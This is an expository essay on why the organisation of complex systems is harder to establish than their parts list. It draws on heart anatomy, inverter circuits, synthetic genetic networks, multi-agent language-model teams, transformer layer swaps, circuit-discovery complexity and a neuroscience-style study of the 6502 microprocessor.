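# Why the organisation of a complex system is harder to understand than its parts, and how decomposition methods deal with this

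## Parts, operations and organisation

Scientists often explain what a system does by describing its mechanism: its parts, what each part does, and how the parts fit together to produce the behaviour. Biologists explain digestion and inheritance this way, and psychologists explain memory this way. In recent years, a growing number of computer scientists have tried to do the same for artificial neural networks. Philosophers came to the subject rather late. For much of the twentieth century, the standard view was that explaining an event means deriving it from a law of nature, which suits physics but fits biology badly. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation*, report that a search of journal titles for "mechanism" together with "protein synthesis" found 302 articles, while the same search with "law" in place of "mechanism" found none.

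The heart is a good first example because most people know roughly what is in it. It pumps blood. It has four chambers, the left and right atria at the top and the left and right ventricles below them, and four valves, the tricuspid, mitral, pulmonary and aortic. The chambers contract and relax, and the valves let blood through only one way. Blood strictly belongs to the wider circulatory system and has a passive role, since the chambers move it.

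Nobody could build a pump from this list, although it looks complete at this level of detail. It leaves out where the parts go. Each atrium empties through a valve into the ventricle below it, and each ventricle empties through another valve into an artery, which leads to the lungs on the right side and to the rest of the body on the left. Somebody with only the list would not know that the mitral valve sits between two chambers and the aortic valve at an exit, or which way either of them faces. The list also omits the order and timing of the contractions. The two atria contract together, and then the two ventricles do. Even in the correct sequence, a ventricle that contracts before it has filled will push out little blood. The list is also missing at least one part, the pacemaker, a small patch of tissue that keeps time by triggering each beat.

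### The terms

Bechtel and Abrahamsen define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function "in virtue of its component parts, component operations, and their organization", and whose "orchestrated functioning" is responsible for one or more phenomena. Other philosophers have proposed rival definitions, several of which are listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015). The definitions differ on whether a mechanism has to serve a function and whether it has to work regularly. In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver required a mechanism to produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. Bechtel and Abrahamsen worried that this keeps attention on linear processes. A later "minimal" definition requires neither function nor regularity. All of these definitions require the parts to interact or be organised in some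 way.

A phenomenon is the behaviour of a system that an explanation has to account for, in this case the pumping of blood. It comes first because it determines what belongs to the mechanism. A heart also makes a sound, and the list of what explains that sound would be different, with the closing of the valves near the top.

An operation is what a part does, such as pumping, inhibiting or copying a value. Typically, one part starts or sustains the operation, and another part moves, changes in some property or turns into something else. The operations of the parts can look quite unlike the behaviour of the whole. For example, heart valves open and close, while the heart as a whole pumps blood.

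A working part is a part that performs an operation contributing to the phenomenon. The definition needs the last condition because one can dice any system into cubes, an example Bechtel and Abrahamsen borrow from Craver. Even if a catalogue of a heart's cubes were complete and accurate, no cube would do anything that helps explain pumping.

Organisation covers which parts affect which, in what direction, how strongly, where and when. Some properties of a heart do not depend on its organisation. Its mass, for example, is the sum of the masses of its parts, however they are arranged.

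### Taking a system apart and rebuilding it

An investigator can decompose a system structurally, by dividing it into parts, or functionally, by dividing its activity into operations. Researchers in different fields often do the two separately, and someone has to reconcile the results later.

In studying how cells get energy from food, scientists have described operations without identifying the parts that perform them, and have found parts without knowing what they do. Biochemists can describe the breakdown of sugar as a series of chemical reactions, listing the substance that enters each reaction and the one that results. This description can be correct but still leave out the enzymes, the active parts that drive the reactions. In 1952, the microscopist George Palade described the folded inner membrane of the mitochondrion, a small body inside the cell, several years before researchers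 recognised what the folds were for.

Localisation joins the two kinds of decomposition by assigning each operation to the part that performs it. By the middle of the century, cell biologists had divided the energy-harvesting process into three main operations and located one in the fluid outside the mitochondrion, one in its interior, and one on the folds of its inner membrane.

Successfully localising an operation in a part is also evidence that the part is real. In 1949 Palade and Albert Claude argued that the Golgi apparatus, which microscopists had been reporting in cells since the nineteenth century, was an artefact of the stains. They had good reason to think so, because they had produced similar-looking structures from materials much like those in the stains. Palade later found that newly made proteins travel to the Golgi area and collect there in packets for secretion. Serious doubts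 about the structure, including Palade's own, then ended.

Recomposition means rebuilding the system from the proposed parts and organisation, physically or in a model, to see whether it behaves as the original does. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Decomposing, Recomposing, and Situating Circadian Mechanisms* (2009), use the word a little more loosely to include reassembling a system in thought. They hold that scientists have not explained a phenomenon until they have recomposed the system. Localisation alone is not enough, because a biologist could know where in the cell each of the three operations takes place and still not know how they affect one another, for instance through feedback, where the product of a late step slows down an earlier one.

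### Two things that organisation is not

A system's organisation can differ from its physical layout, though people easily confuse the two because position matters a great deal in many machines, as it does in the heart. The left and right ventricles share a wall, but in a healthy adult no blood crosses it. Blood leaving the right ventricle passes through the lungs and the left atrium before it reaches the left ventricle. Conversely, adrenaline from the glands above the kidneys speeds up the heart from a distance. *Discovering Complexity* (Bechtel and Richardson, 1993), the book that brought decomposition and localisation into this literature, allows even a single functional unit to be scattered through a system.

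A wiring diagram supplies much of what a list of parts lacks, because it shows which parts connect to which. In *Components and Connections*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky imagines a process called Builder that stacks toy blocks into towers and consists of simpler processes such as Find, Get and Put. He argues that nobody could predict what Builder does from a list of these simpler processes alone. One must also know how they are organised, "that is, who talks to whom". That phrase alone describes wiring, but Minsky adds that one must also know how each part interacts with others.

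The extra requirement matters because a line between two boxes can stand for an effect that is strong or negligible, excitatory or inhibitory, immediate or delayed by an hour. Labels can supply some of this information, but Bechtel and Abrahamsen observe that even then a diagram with arrows "doesn't do anything". The reader has to imagine the operations running together before the diagram can explain any behaviour.

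### The anatomy of a trained network

Artificial neural networks are an unusual test of these ideas, because anyone who has a network's file can read every number in it. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a very long series of simple calculations, mostly multiplications and additions. The weights are the stored numbers it multiplies by, and a large model has billions of them. A neuron is a small unit of the calculation that multiplies each of its several inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, which in many networks turns any negative sum into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Engineers arrange neurons in layers, and the outputs of one layer serve as inputs to later ones.

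Most current language models are transformers, which add a residual stream and attention heads to this picture. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. That list is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum that the layers read from and add to. Each token's position in the text has its own sum. At each position, an attention head calculates how relevant each token so far is and brings in a mix of information from those tokens, weighted by relevance. Heads therefore move information between positions, whereas neurons work on each position separately. If *x* is the list of numbers at some position on entry to a layer, the list on exit is *x* + *a* + *n*, where *a* is what the layer's heads add and *n* is what its neurons add. After the last layer, the model converts the final sum into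 a probability for every possible next token.

Because every layer adds to the same sum, a component can in principle read what any component in an earlier layer added. Engineers know this wiring diagram exactly, but it connects nearly every component to nearly every later one and doesn't show which connections matter for a particular task. Physical layout helps even less, since where a weight sits in a chip's memory doesn't affect the calculation. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2024) applies the philosophers' vocabulary to neural networks and treats neurons as mathematical abstractions of hardware components.

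Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what goes on inside trained networks, and its basic unit is the feature: a pattern of activity inside the network that stands for some property of the input or output. One example in Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey of the field, is a curve detector in a vision model, which responds to images that contain a curve. Formally, they say, a feature is a direction in the network's activation space, which means a particular set of proportions among the activations of many neurons. In the simplest case only one neuron has a share in it. (The word causes some confusion. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use "feature" sometimes for the pattern inside the network and sometimes for the thing it stands for, the curve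 itself. Only the pattern could be a part of a mechanism.)

A circuit is a set of network components and the connections between them that together carry out a task. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka write the whole network as a graph *G* = (*V*, *E*), where *V* is the set of neurons and *E* the set of weighted connections, and a circuit as a subgraph *C* = (*V*<sub>C</sub>, *E*<sub>C</sub>), with *V*<sub>C</sub> ⊆ *V* and *E*<sub>C</sub> ⊆ *E*. The connections in a circuit therefore have directions, and their weights give some indication of their strength, but researchers still have to find out what passes along each connection on a given input.

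Engineers choose the network's architecture (how many layers, how many heads, how many neurons in each layer) and its training data, but an automatic procedure sets the weights. The weights start as random numbers. The procedure runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats the cycle a very large number of times. Any division of labour in the network comes from this process, and Rabiza notes that programmers often did not foresee it. The UC San Diego lecture slides *Organization and Levels of Organization* contrast engineers, who build mechanisms from parts they already have, with scientists, who must start from the finished mechanism and work back to its parts, operations and organisation. Trained networks are unusual in that engineers make them and then have to study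 them as a biologist would.

The components that engineers can name are also not necessarily the working parts. Williams and colleagues write that neurons, weights and attention heads often don't correspond neatly to functional roles. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and a common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping patterns. A full inventory of a network's neurons may therefore be closer to Craver's cubes than to a list of chambers and valves.

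### The comparative claim

The claim is that an investigator can correctly list a system's parts without knowing how they are organised, and that working out the organisation usually takes more work than listing the parts. Bechtel and Abrahamsen make a version of this claim in their 2009 paper, where they write that decomposition is challenging but recomposition "often is even more difficult". Kästner and Crook make a related complaint about artificial intelligence in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), arguing that researchers who explain a trained system piece by piece fail to show how it works as a whole.

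One clear example would show that someone can have a correct list without knowing the organisation. Finding out whether the organisation usually takes more work requires comparing many systems, some of which might show the opposite. "Usually" is also stronger than Bechtel and Abrahamsen's "often".

A working part, by definition, contributes to the phenomenon, so nobody can be certain that a list of working parts is correct without knowing something about how those parts act together. Bechtel and Abrahamsen say that researchers may take a mechanism apart and reassemble it largely at the same time. Anyone who compares the difficulty of identifying the parts with that of understanding their organisation therefore has to decide which work belongs to which task.

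## How the same parts behave differently when rearranged

A heart's ability to pump depends on how its parts are organised, while its mass does not. In *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, Wimsatt (2006) offers a test for distinguishing these two kinds of property. The test is useful because many properties seem independent of organisation until someone tries an unusual arrangement.

### Wimsatt's four conditions

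For Wimsatt, a property of a whole is aggregative if it meets four conditions:

1. It stays the same when someone rearranges the parts, or exchanges them for equivalent ones.
2. Adding or removing parts changes only how much of the property there is.
3. It stays the same when someone divides the system into groups of parts and puts the groups back together.
4. The parts do not help or hinder one another in producing it.

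The mass of a system does not depend on how its parts are organised. If the parts have masses *m*<sub>1</sub>, *m*<sub>2</sub>, …, *m*<sub>n</sub>, then the mass of the whole is *M* = *m*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub> + … + *m*<sub>n</sub>. Rearranging or regrouping the parts does not change this total, because the masses can be added in any order or in batches. An extra part raises the total by its own mass, and no part becomes heavier because of its neighbours.

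Mass is the only example in Wimsatt's table that he counts as truly aggregative. Volume comes close, but salt and water take up less room after the salt dissolves than they did separately. A pile of rocks has the same mass in any order, but it may collapse if the largest rock is on top. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, fails the fourth condition because its four subunits take up and release oxygen more efficiently together than they would separately.

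A simple electronic oscillator fails all four conditions. It consists of a coil, a capacitor and a resistor joined in a closed loop with a voltage source. If the resistance is low, switching on the circuit makes current surge back and forth round the loop for a while. None of the parts does this alone. Without the capacitor, the oscillation disappears completely instead of shrinking by a quarter, and neither half of the circuit oscillates on its own. Wiring both ends of the capacitor to the same point would also stop the oscillation, even with every part still present. The parts also cooperate, since the oscillation consists of the coil and the capacitor passing energy to and fro.

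Wimsatt calls a property emergent when it depends on the organisation of the parts in this way, but he does not mean that it is mysterious. Physicists can calculate the oscillator's frequency from the properties of its parts, provided the parts are joined in a loop. When the resistance is small, the frequency is about 1/(2π√(*LC*)), where *L* is the coil's inductance and *C* is the capacitor's capacitance.

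His example of a property that merely looks aggregative is the total amplification of a row of amplifiers, each of which multiplies a signal's strength. Three amplifiers that multiply by 2, 3 and 5 multiply by 30 in any order. Multiplication can satisfy the conditions as well as addition can. But suppose the signal goes through the first amplifier and then splits between the other two, whose outputs add. The total is now 2 × (3 + 5) = 16, but swapping the first and last amplifiers makes it 5 × (3 + 2) = 25. The total was independent of order in the first case only because the amplifiers were in a row.

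Even when real amplifiers are connected in a row, their order matters, because each has a limited output. Suppose one doubles a signal but cannot put out more than 10 volts, and another multiplies it by five and can put out up to 50. If a 4-volt signal goes through the doubler first, it becomes 8 volts and then 40. In the other order, it becomes 20 volts, and the doubler then puts out only 10. Wimsatt thinks that wrongly concluding that arrangement doesn't matter is almost the rule in the study of complex systems. People test a few familiar arrangements, find that nothing changes, and forget how few they tried.

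### Three inverters

An inverter is an electronic component that turns an input of 0 into an output of 1, and an input of 1 into an output of 0. Three identical inverters, A, B and C, are enough to show how much a circuit's behaviour can depend on the arrangement of its parts.

Suppose first that inverters A, B and C form an open chain, in which A's output goes to B and B's to C. If the input to A is 1, A gives 0, B gives 1 and C gives 0. If the input is 0, C gives 1. The chain therefore inverts its input, as a single inverter does.

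Now connect C's output back to A's input, so that the three form a ring with no input from outside. Write the state of the ring as the outputs of A, B and C in that order, and suppose that all three update together at each tick of a clock:

A<sub>next</sub> = not C, B<sub>next</sub> = not A, C<sub>next</sub> = not B.

Starting from 100, C is 0, so A stays at 1. A is 1, so B stays at 0. B is 0, so C changes to 1, and the new state is 101. Applying the same rules again and again gives

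100 → 101 → 001 → 011 → 010 → 110 → 100,

and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Each inverter's output is 1 for three ticks and then 0 for three ticks, so the ring can serve as a timer. It cannot settle, because with an odd number of inverters there is no state in which every output is the opposite of the one before it. The two states missing from the cycle, 000 and 111, alternate with each other.

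In the last arrangement, only A and B form a ring. If the state is 10, A stays at 1 because B is 0, and B stays at 0 because A is 1. The state 01 persists for the same reason. The pair therefore stores one bit, and C can be connected to it to pass the inverted bit to other circuitry. The same three components can thus work as an inverter, a timer or a memory, depending on how they are arranged.

Timing can also change the behaviour, even when the connections stay the same. If both inverters in the pair start at 0 and update together, the pair alternates between 00 and 11 forever. If one updates first, the pair settles into 10 or 01 and stays there. Similarly, a ring of three that starts at 000 joins the six-state cycle if its inverters update one at a time.

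The open chain also shows how meeting only some of Wimsatt's conditions can mislead. Swapping identical inverters in a chain has no effect, but removing one reverses the chain's behaviour, because a chain of three inverts its input and a chain of two passes it on unchanged.

Anyone can work all of this out by hand, because the parts are simple and the connections are known in advance. The example proves that organisation matters but gives no reason to think it is hard to discover.

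### The same genes in many networks

Living cells contain parts that work rather like inverters. A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell can use to make a protein. A shorter stretch in front of the gene, called the promoter, controls how much of that protein the cell makes. Some proteins, called repressors, attach to particular promoters and shut them down. The cell therefore makes little protein from the genes a repressor controls when that repressor is plentiful, and a lot when it is scarce.

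In 2000, Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler put three repressor genes into the bacterium *E. coli* so that each repressed the next in a ring. The protein levels rose and fell, somewhat irregularly, and the network became known as the repressilator. In the same year, Timothy Gardner, Charles Cantor and James Collins built a genetic toggle switch from two genes that repress each other. A signal could put bacteria with the switch into either of two states, and they stayed in that state after the signal was gone. These networks are biological versions of the three-inverter and two-inverter rings.

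Both teams chose an arrangement for the behaviour they wanted. In *Combinatorial Synthesis of Genetic Networks* (2002), Guet, Elowitz and colleagues instead made many arrangements of the same few parts and tested what each one did. They used five promoters and three genes, *lacI*, *tetR* and *cI*, which produce the proteins LacI, TetR and CI. LacI represses two of the promoters, TetR represses a third, and CI represses a fourth and activates the fifth. Any promoter could go in front of any gene, which allows 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 networks, including the repressilator's ring. The genes always sat in the same order on a small loop of DNA, so the physical layout hardly changed. The networks differed in which protein controlled which gene, and how strongly.

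To measure each network's output, Guet and colleagues added a gene for a green fluorescent protein, with a promoter that CI represses, so the bacteria glowed when CI was scarce. The inputs were two chemicals, IPTG, which disables LacI, and aTc, which disables TetR. The team put the networks into two strains of *E. coli*, one of which already had a working *lacI* gene, and screened 271 colonies of one strain and 262 of the other. They grew each colony with neither chemical, with each one alone, and with both.

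Many of the networks behaved like simple logic circuits. Some glowed only when neither chemical was present (NOR), and some glowed unless both were present (NAND). Others glowed only when one particular chemical was present without the other (NOT IF). The team sequenced 30 networks and found 13 different patterns of connection.

Changing a single promoter often changed a network's logic function. Network D133 glowed regardless of the chemicals. Replacing the promoter in front of *lacI* turned it into D038, a NOT IF circuit in one strain and a NAND circuit in the other. A third promoter in the same place turned it into D016, a NOR circuit in both strains. The team had picked the 30 networks because they showed a variety of behaviours, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often a random change of promoter would alter the logic.

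The strain made a difference because the extra *lacI* gene supplied more LacI and in effect became another part of the network. Someone who examined only the loop of DNA the team added would have missed that gene.

### When the connections are the same

Guet and colleagues also found networks that had the same pattern of connections but behaved differently. In the strain without its own *lacI*, D038 was a NOT IF circuit and D052 was a NOR circuit, although their connection diagrams are identical. Networks with different connections could also behave the same way, as with D016 and D052, which are both NOR circuits.

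In D038, TetR represses both its own gene and *lacI*, and LacI represses *cI*. In D052, LacI and TetR have swapped places, so the two circuits' diagrams are identical only if the repressors are treated as interchangeable. If they were interchangeable, D052 would behave like D038 with the roles of the two chemicals swapped. D038 glowed only when aTc was present without IPTG, so D052 should have glowed only when IPTG was present without aTc. Instead, it glowed only when both were absent.

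Part of the explanation is that it takes less repressor to shut down the promoter that TetR controls than the corresponding LacI promoter. The small amount of TetR that D052 produces is therefore enough to shut off *cI*, and the bacteria glow without any chemicals. It is less clear why they stop glowing when IPTG is added, and Guet and colleagues could not deduce the reason from their picture of the network.

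They also tried to predict all the behaviours with a model in which every gene is either on or off. In the model, only three network structures could respond to both chemicals in the strain without its own *lacI*. All three should have been NOT IF circuits, but the experiment also produced NOR circuits.

Mutations could have caused some of the variety, since the construction method introduced up to three into some networks. Among the 30, eight pairs had identical promoters, and three of those pairs behaved differently. Guet and colleagues therefore rebuilt several networks from scratch and tested them in the strain with its own *lacI*. All five rebuilt copies of D016 behaved as expected, as did five of seven copies of D038 and six of seven of D052. The sequenced regions of D038 and D052 also contained no mutations, so mutations are unlikely to explain the difference between those two.

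The experiment is good evidence that well-studied parts and a correct wiring diagram may not be enough to predict a network's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about whether the missing knowledge concerns the parts or their organisation. The strengths of the connections are part of the network's organisation, but the amount of repressor needed to shut down a promoter is also a property of that promoter. Guet and colleagues thought that unknown interactions between the proteins, the DNA and the rest of the cell might also be involved, in which case the list of parts and operations was incomplete.

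### The same language models in different teams

Software developers now face a version of this problem with AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task step by step, using tools such as web search and responding to the results. A developer can give a task to one agent or to a team organised in one of several ways. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five arrangements, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of test tasks, in 260 combinations. Each arrangement had the same tools and task instructions and was allowed a similar amount of computation.

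One arrangement was a single agent. In an independent team, several agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. A centralised team has an orchestrator, an extra agent that hands out the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, every agent exchanges messages with every other. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and allows some messages between the other agents.

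For three of the six sets of tasks, the table shows the single agent's average score and how much higher or lower each team scored, as a percentage of the single agent's score.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +73.1% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
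| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −39.1% |

A centralised team was the best choice for financial analysis but did about half as well as a single agent at planning. Kim and colleagues looked at records of the agents' work to find out why. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Only the third job was necessary, and the team used much of its budget on messages. But in financial analysis, agents could usefully search news, company filings and other sources at the same time.

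The parts also vary somewhat in these comparisons. A team divides the budget among several agents, so each has less than a single agent working alone, and a centralised team has an orchestrator that an independent team lacks. The cleanest comparison is between independent and decentralised teams, which differ mainly in whether the agents communicate. On the planning tasks, independent teams scored 17.0% and decentralised teams 33.2%, so communication nearly doubled the score, though both did worse than a single agent. The gap was much smaller on financial analysis.

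Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, against 4.4 for centralised teams. They estimated these figures from the extra computational work that coordination failures caused. When they counted failed tasks instead, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

They also fitted a statistical model to predict scores from measurements of the team, the task and the language model. It accounted for about 37% of the variation in scores in data held back from the fitting, but identified the best arrangement in 87% of the held-back cases, so ranking arrangements was apparently easier than predicting their scores. The size of the gains may well differ with stronger language models, because those in the main comparison date from 2025 or earlier and teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could do more than about 45%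 of the tasks. Two of the six sets, on software engineering and command-line work, also used only 20 tasks for each combination.

The number of agents matters as well as their arrangement. If a team's token use were aggregative, each agent would use the same number of tokens whatever the size of the team. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in teams of agents building applications, the number of tokens each agent used fell as the team grew to around eight agents, and then rose. Token use therefore fails Wimsatt's fourth condition, because the presence of some agents changes how much the others use. This result does not measure the quality of the applications.

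### Swapping the layers of a transformer

Rearrangement does not always have a large effect. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Vedang Lad and colleagues deleted single layers from trained language models and swapped neighbouring ones, without retraining the models. Changes to the first and last layers did the most damage, but the models often made much the same predictions as before when middle layers were changed.

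The residual stream suggests a reason. Each layer adds something to a running sum, so let *f*(*x*) and *g*(*x*) be what two neighbouring layers add when the sum on entry is *x*. In the original order, the sum on exit is

*x* + *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x* + *f*(*x*)),

and with the layers swapped it is

*x* + *g*(*x*) + *f*(*x* + *g*(*x*)).

The two orders generally give different outputs. But if each layer adds nearly the same thing whether or not the other has already acted, both outputs are close to *x* + *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*), and the order hardly matters. The two layers then nearly meet Wimsatt's conditions, at least for the predictions the experimenters measured. If the second layer depends heavily on what the first one added, swapping them should worsen the predictions.

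As with the row of amplifiers, it is easy to generalise too far from this result. Two neighbouring layers may be nearly interchangeable but fail if moved to opposite ends of the network. A small average effect could also hide a large one on some rare task that needs the layers in their original order. Even so, these experiments count against the claim that changing a system's organisation always changes its behaviour.

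### Explaining behaviour by connections alone

If the same arrangement produces the same behaviour in quite different materials, perhaps one can explain the behaviour without saying much about the parts. Arnon Levy and William Bechtel defend a similar view in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* (2013). They say philosophers of mechanism have tended to stress the specific details of parts and operations. They argue that scientists can successfully study one important kind of organisation, the pattern of causal connections, by leaving out most of those details and using tools such as graph theory, the mathematics of points and the lines between them.

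One example comes from research on network motifs, which are small patterns of connection that recur in biological networks. In a well-known motif called the feedforward loop, gene A switches on gene B, and A and B both act on gene C. Suppose C needs both A and B before it switches on. A brief burst of A then has no effect on C, because A has gone by the time enough B has built up. A longer burst switches C on. The loop therefore filters out short signals, and a biologist can see why without knowing which genes A, B and C are.

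The rings of inverters support this view too. Two components that suppress each other can hold either of two states, in a computer chip or in a bacterium, for much the same reason. A biologist who described all the chemistry of the toggle switch without mentioning that the two genes repress each other would have left out the main point.

How much detail an explanation can safely leave out varies from case to case. If C needs only one of A and B, the same three arrows no longer filter out short signals. C switches on at once, and it stays on for a while after A has gone because some B remains. The explanation of the filter therefore depends on how C combines its inputs as well as on the connections. D038 and D052 are a harder case, because their behaviour differed even though the abstract diagram was correct. This is consistent with Levy and Bechtel's claim, since they defend a strategy that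 succeeds for some mechanisms and do not say that connections determine the behaviour of every one. But an investigator who has only the diagram may not know whether it describes a mechanism for which the strategy works.

### Whether a part stays the same when it moves

A more general objection is that a part may no longer be the same part in a new context. If so, comparing two arrangements of "the same parts" partly means comparing different parts. In a 1996 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stuart Glennan required that it be possible in principle to take a part out of a mechanism and study its properties elsewhere. The encyclopedia notes that this may be too strict for the short-lived parts of some biochemical mechanisms.

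Wimsatt uses a distinction from the biologist Richard Levins. In what Levins called a composed system, such as an engineer's circuit, studying each part separately can reveal everything about the parts. Each part affects the signals that reach the others but not how the others respond to a signal. In an evolved system, the parts have developed together, and it may be hard even to decide what the parts are.

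The inverters belong to a composed system. An inverter's output keeps changing in the ring, unlike in the open chain, but only because its input keeps changing, and its rule is the same in both. In haemoglobin, by contrast, when one subunit takes up oxygen, the others bind it more readily, so measurements on a separate subunit would give a misleading idea of how it responds inside the whole protein. The objection has much more force here, because moving the part changes its rule.

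The genetic networks seem to fall somewhere in between. LacI binds to the same promoters in every network, but the cell can change how much LacI there is and perhaps how it acts. Guet and colleagues partly checked this by measuring the activity of each promoter in D038 separately. The measurements fitted their explanation of how the network works in the strain without its own *lacI*, but the same reasoning could not explain why D038 became a NAND circuit in the other strain.

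A trained transformer is closer to the circuit in one respect, because a layer's weights fix what it adds for every possible input, so a moved layer still computes the same function. But training adjusted those weights for the inputs the layer normally receives, and moving the layer changes its inputs. If the network then fails, the experimenter learns that the layer depends on its position, but still has to find out what it did there.

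## Why organisation is harder to establish than a list of parts

An investigator who knows that organisation matters still has to find out how a particular system is organised. There are four main arguments that this is usually harder than listing the parts. They start from different premises, and none applies equally well to a worm, a computer chip and a trained neural network.

### Counting the arrangements

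One argument is simple arithmetic. Suppose an investigator has found *n* parts and wants to know which of them affect which. Each part could affect any of the other *n* − 1, so there are *n*(*n* − 1) possible links, counting A's effect on B separately from B's effect on A. If every link may be absent, exciting or inhibiting, the number of possible arrangements is

3<sup>*n*(*n*−1)</sup>.

The number of possible parts lists grows much more slowly than the number of possible ways to organise the parts. If each of *n* candidates either is or is not a working part, there are only 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible lists.

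| Candidates | Possible lists | Possible links | Possible arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 729 |
| 4 | 16 | 12 | 531,441 |
| 5 | 32 | 20 | about 3.5 billion |
| 6 | 64 | 30 | about 206 trillion |

Adding a sixth part doubles the number of possible lists but multiplies the number of possible arrangements by 59,049. The formula undercounts the arrangements because it ignores the strength and delay of each link and any effect a part has on itself.

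Constraints on a system's wiring help only an investigator who knows about them, which weakens the usual objection that real wiring is sparse and constrained. If five parts are known to receive input from exactly one other part each, every part has four possible sources and two possible signs, which makes 8<sup>5</sup> = 32,768 arrangements instead of 3.5 billion. In a bacterial network of three genes that can each excite, inhibit or have no effect on every gene, including themselves, there are 3<sup>9</sup> = 19,683 possible arrangements. Guet and colleagues built such networks using five promoters, so they knew that only 125 arrangements were possible.

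A more serious objection is that the number of possibilities is a poor guide to the amount of work. A shuffled pack of cards can be in any of about 8 × 10<sup>67</sup> orders, yet a child can sort it in a few minutes. Similarly, an investigator who can test each link separately needs only 20 tests for five parts, since 20 tests with three possible results each can identify one arrangement among 3.5 billion. The number of tests for *n* parts is *n*(*n* − 1), so 20 parts need 380 tests, which is still far fewer than the number of possible arrangements.

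The counting argument therefore matters most where investigators cannot test the links separately. If A excites B and B excites C, stimulating A will change C even if A has no direct link to C. To rule out a direct link, the investigator has to stimulate A while holding B constant and blocking any other indirect route from A to C.

### How hard it is to search for a circuit

To judge more exactly whether a large number of possibilities makes a problem hard, computer scientists look at how the time needed to solve it grows with its size. Checking every subset of *n* neurons takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> tests, which is about a million for 20 neurons and about 10<sup>30</sup> for 100. A method that takes *n*<sup>2</sup> steps needs only 10,000 for 100 neurons. A problem counts as tractable if some method solves every case in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. Nobody has found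 such a method for the problems that computer scientists call intractable, and most experts believe none exists.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied the search for circuits in this way. They used multilayer perceptrons, plain neural networks with layers of neurons and no attention heads. One problem they studied is to find the smallest set of neurons that, with all the others removed, gives the same output as the whole network on a particular input. They proved that this problem and many others like it are intractable. Several remain intractable even when an approximate answer is acceptable, or when certain features of the network, such as the number of layers, are kept small.

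They also proved that some more modest problems are tractable, such as finding a circuit that reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron it cannot do without. An investigator can remove neurons one at a time, in any order, until the output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit needs that neuron to reproduce the output. If a network with no neurons gives the wrong output, the output must change at some point, so there is no need to check every subset. But the circuit may still contain many neurons that contribute nothing.

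These are worst-case results, meaning that any method will be slow on some networks, but those networks may look nothing like the ones that training produces. Finding the shortest delivery route is intractable in the same sense, yet delivery companies plan good routes every day. Adolfi and colleagues also show how to convert some of their hard problems into better-understood ones that have practical shortcuts.

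The proofs are also only partly about organisation. Finding the smallest circuit means finding which neurons belong in it, which is as much a question about the list of working parts as about how they are organised.

### Removing parts one at a time

Another argument is that an investigator can often study a part on its own, while the organisation shows only when the parts work together. The standard experiment is to remove a part and see what changes. A system of twenty parts allows 20 single removals, but there are 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 combinations of parts present and absent. Single removals can be misleading when one part can compensate for the loss of another. Most people can live normally with either kidney but cannot live with neither, so someone who only removed one would conclude that kidneys hardly matter.

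The best-known test of single removals used a computer chip. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Engineers understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check whether the methods led to the right answer. Another team had already photographed the chip under a microscope and traced every connection between its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches.

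In place of an animal's behaviour, Jonas and Kording used three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the system still got as far as drawing the first frame of each game. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two of the games, and 186 for only one. (The figures add up to one more than the number of transistors, presumably because of a slip.)

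The chip's transistors make up simple circuits, such as adders, that all sorts of programs use, so none of those 186 is a *Donkey Kong* transistor. Jonas and Kording call the result of the removals "grossly misleading". The removals correctly identified which transistors each game needed to start, but showed almost nothing about what those transistors did together.

Methods that removed nothing had similar problems. Some transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Jonas and Kording also used a statistical technique that infers influence by checking whether one region's past activity helps predict another's. It correctly detected that the chip's registers, which hold the numbers in use, affect the accumulator, where the results of arithmetic collect. For *Pitfall*, it missed the accumulator's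 influence on the registers.

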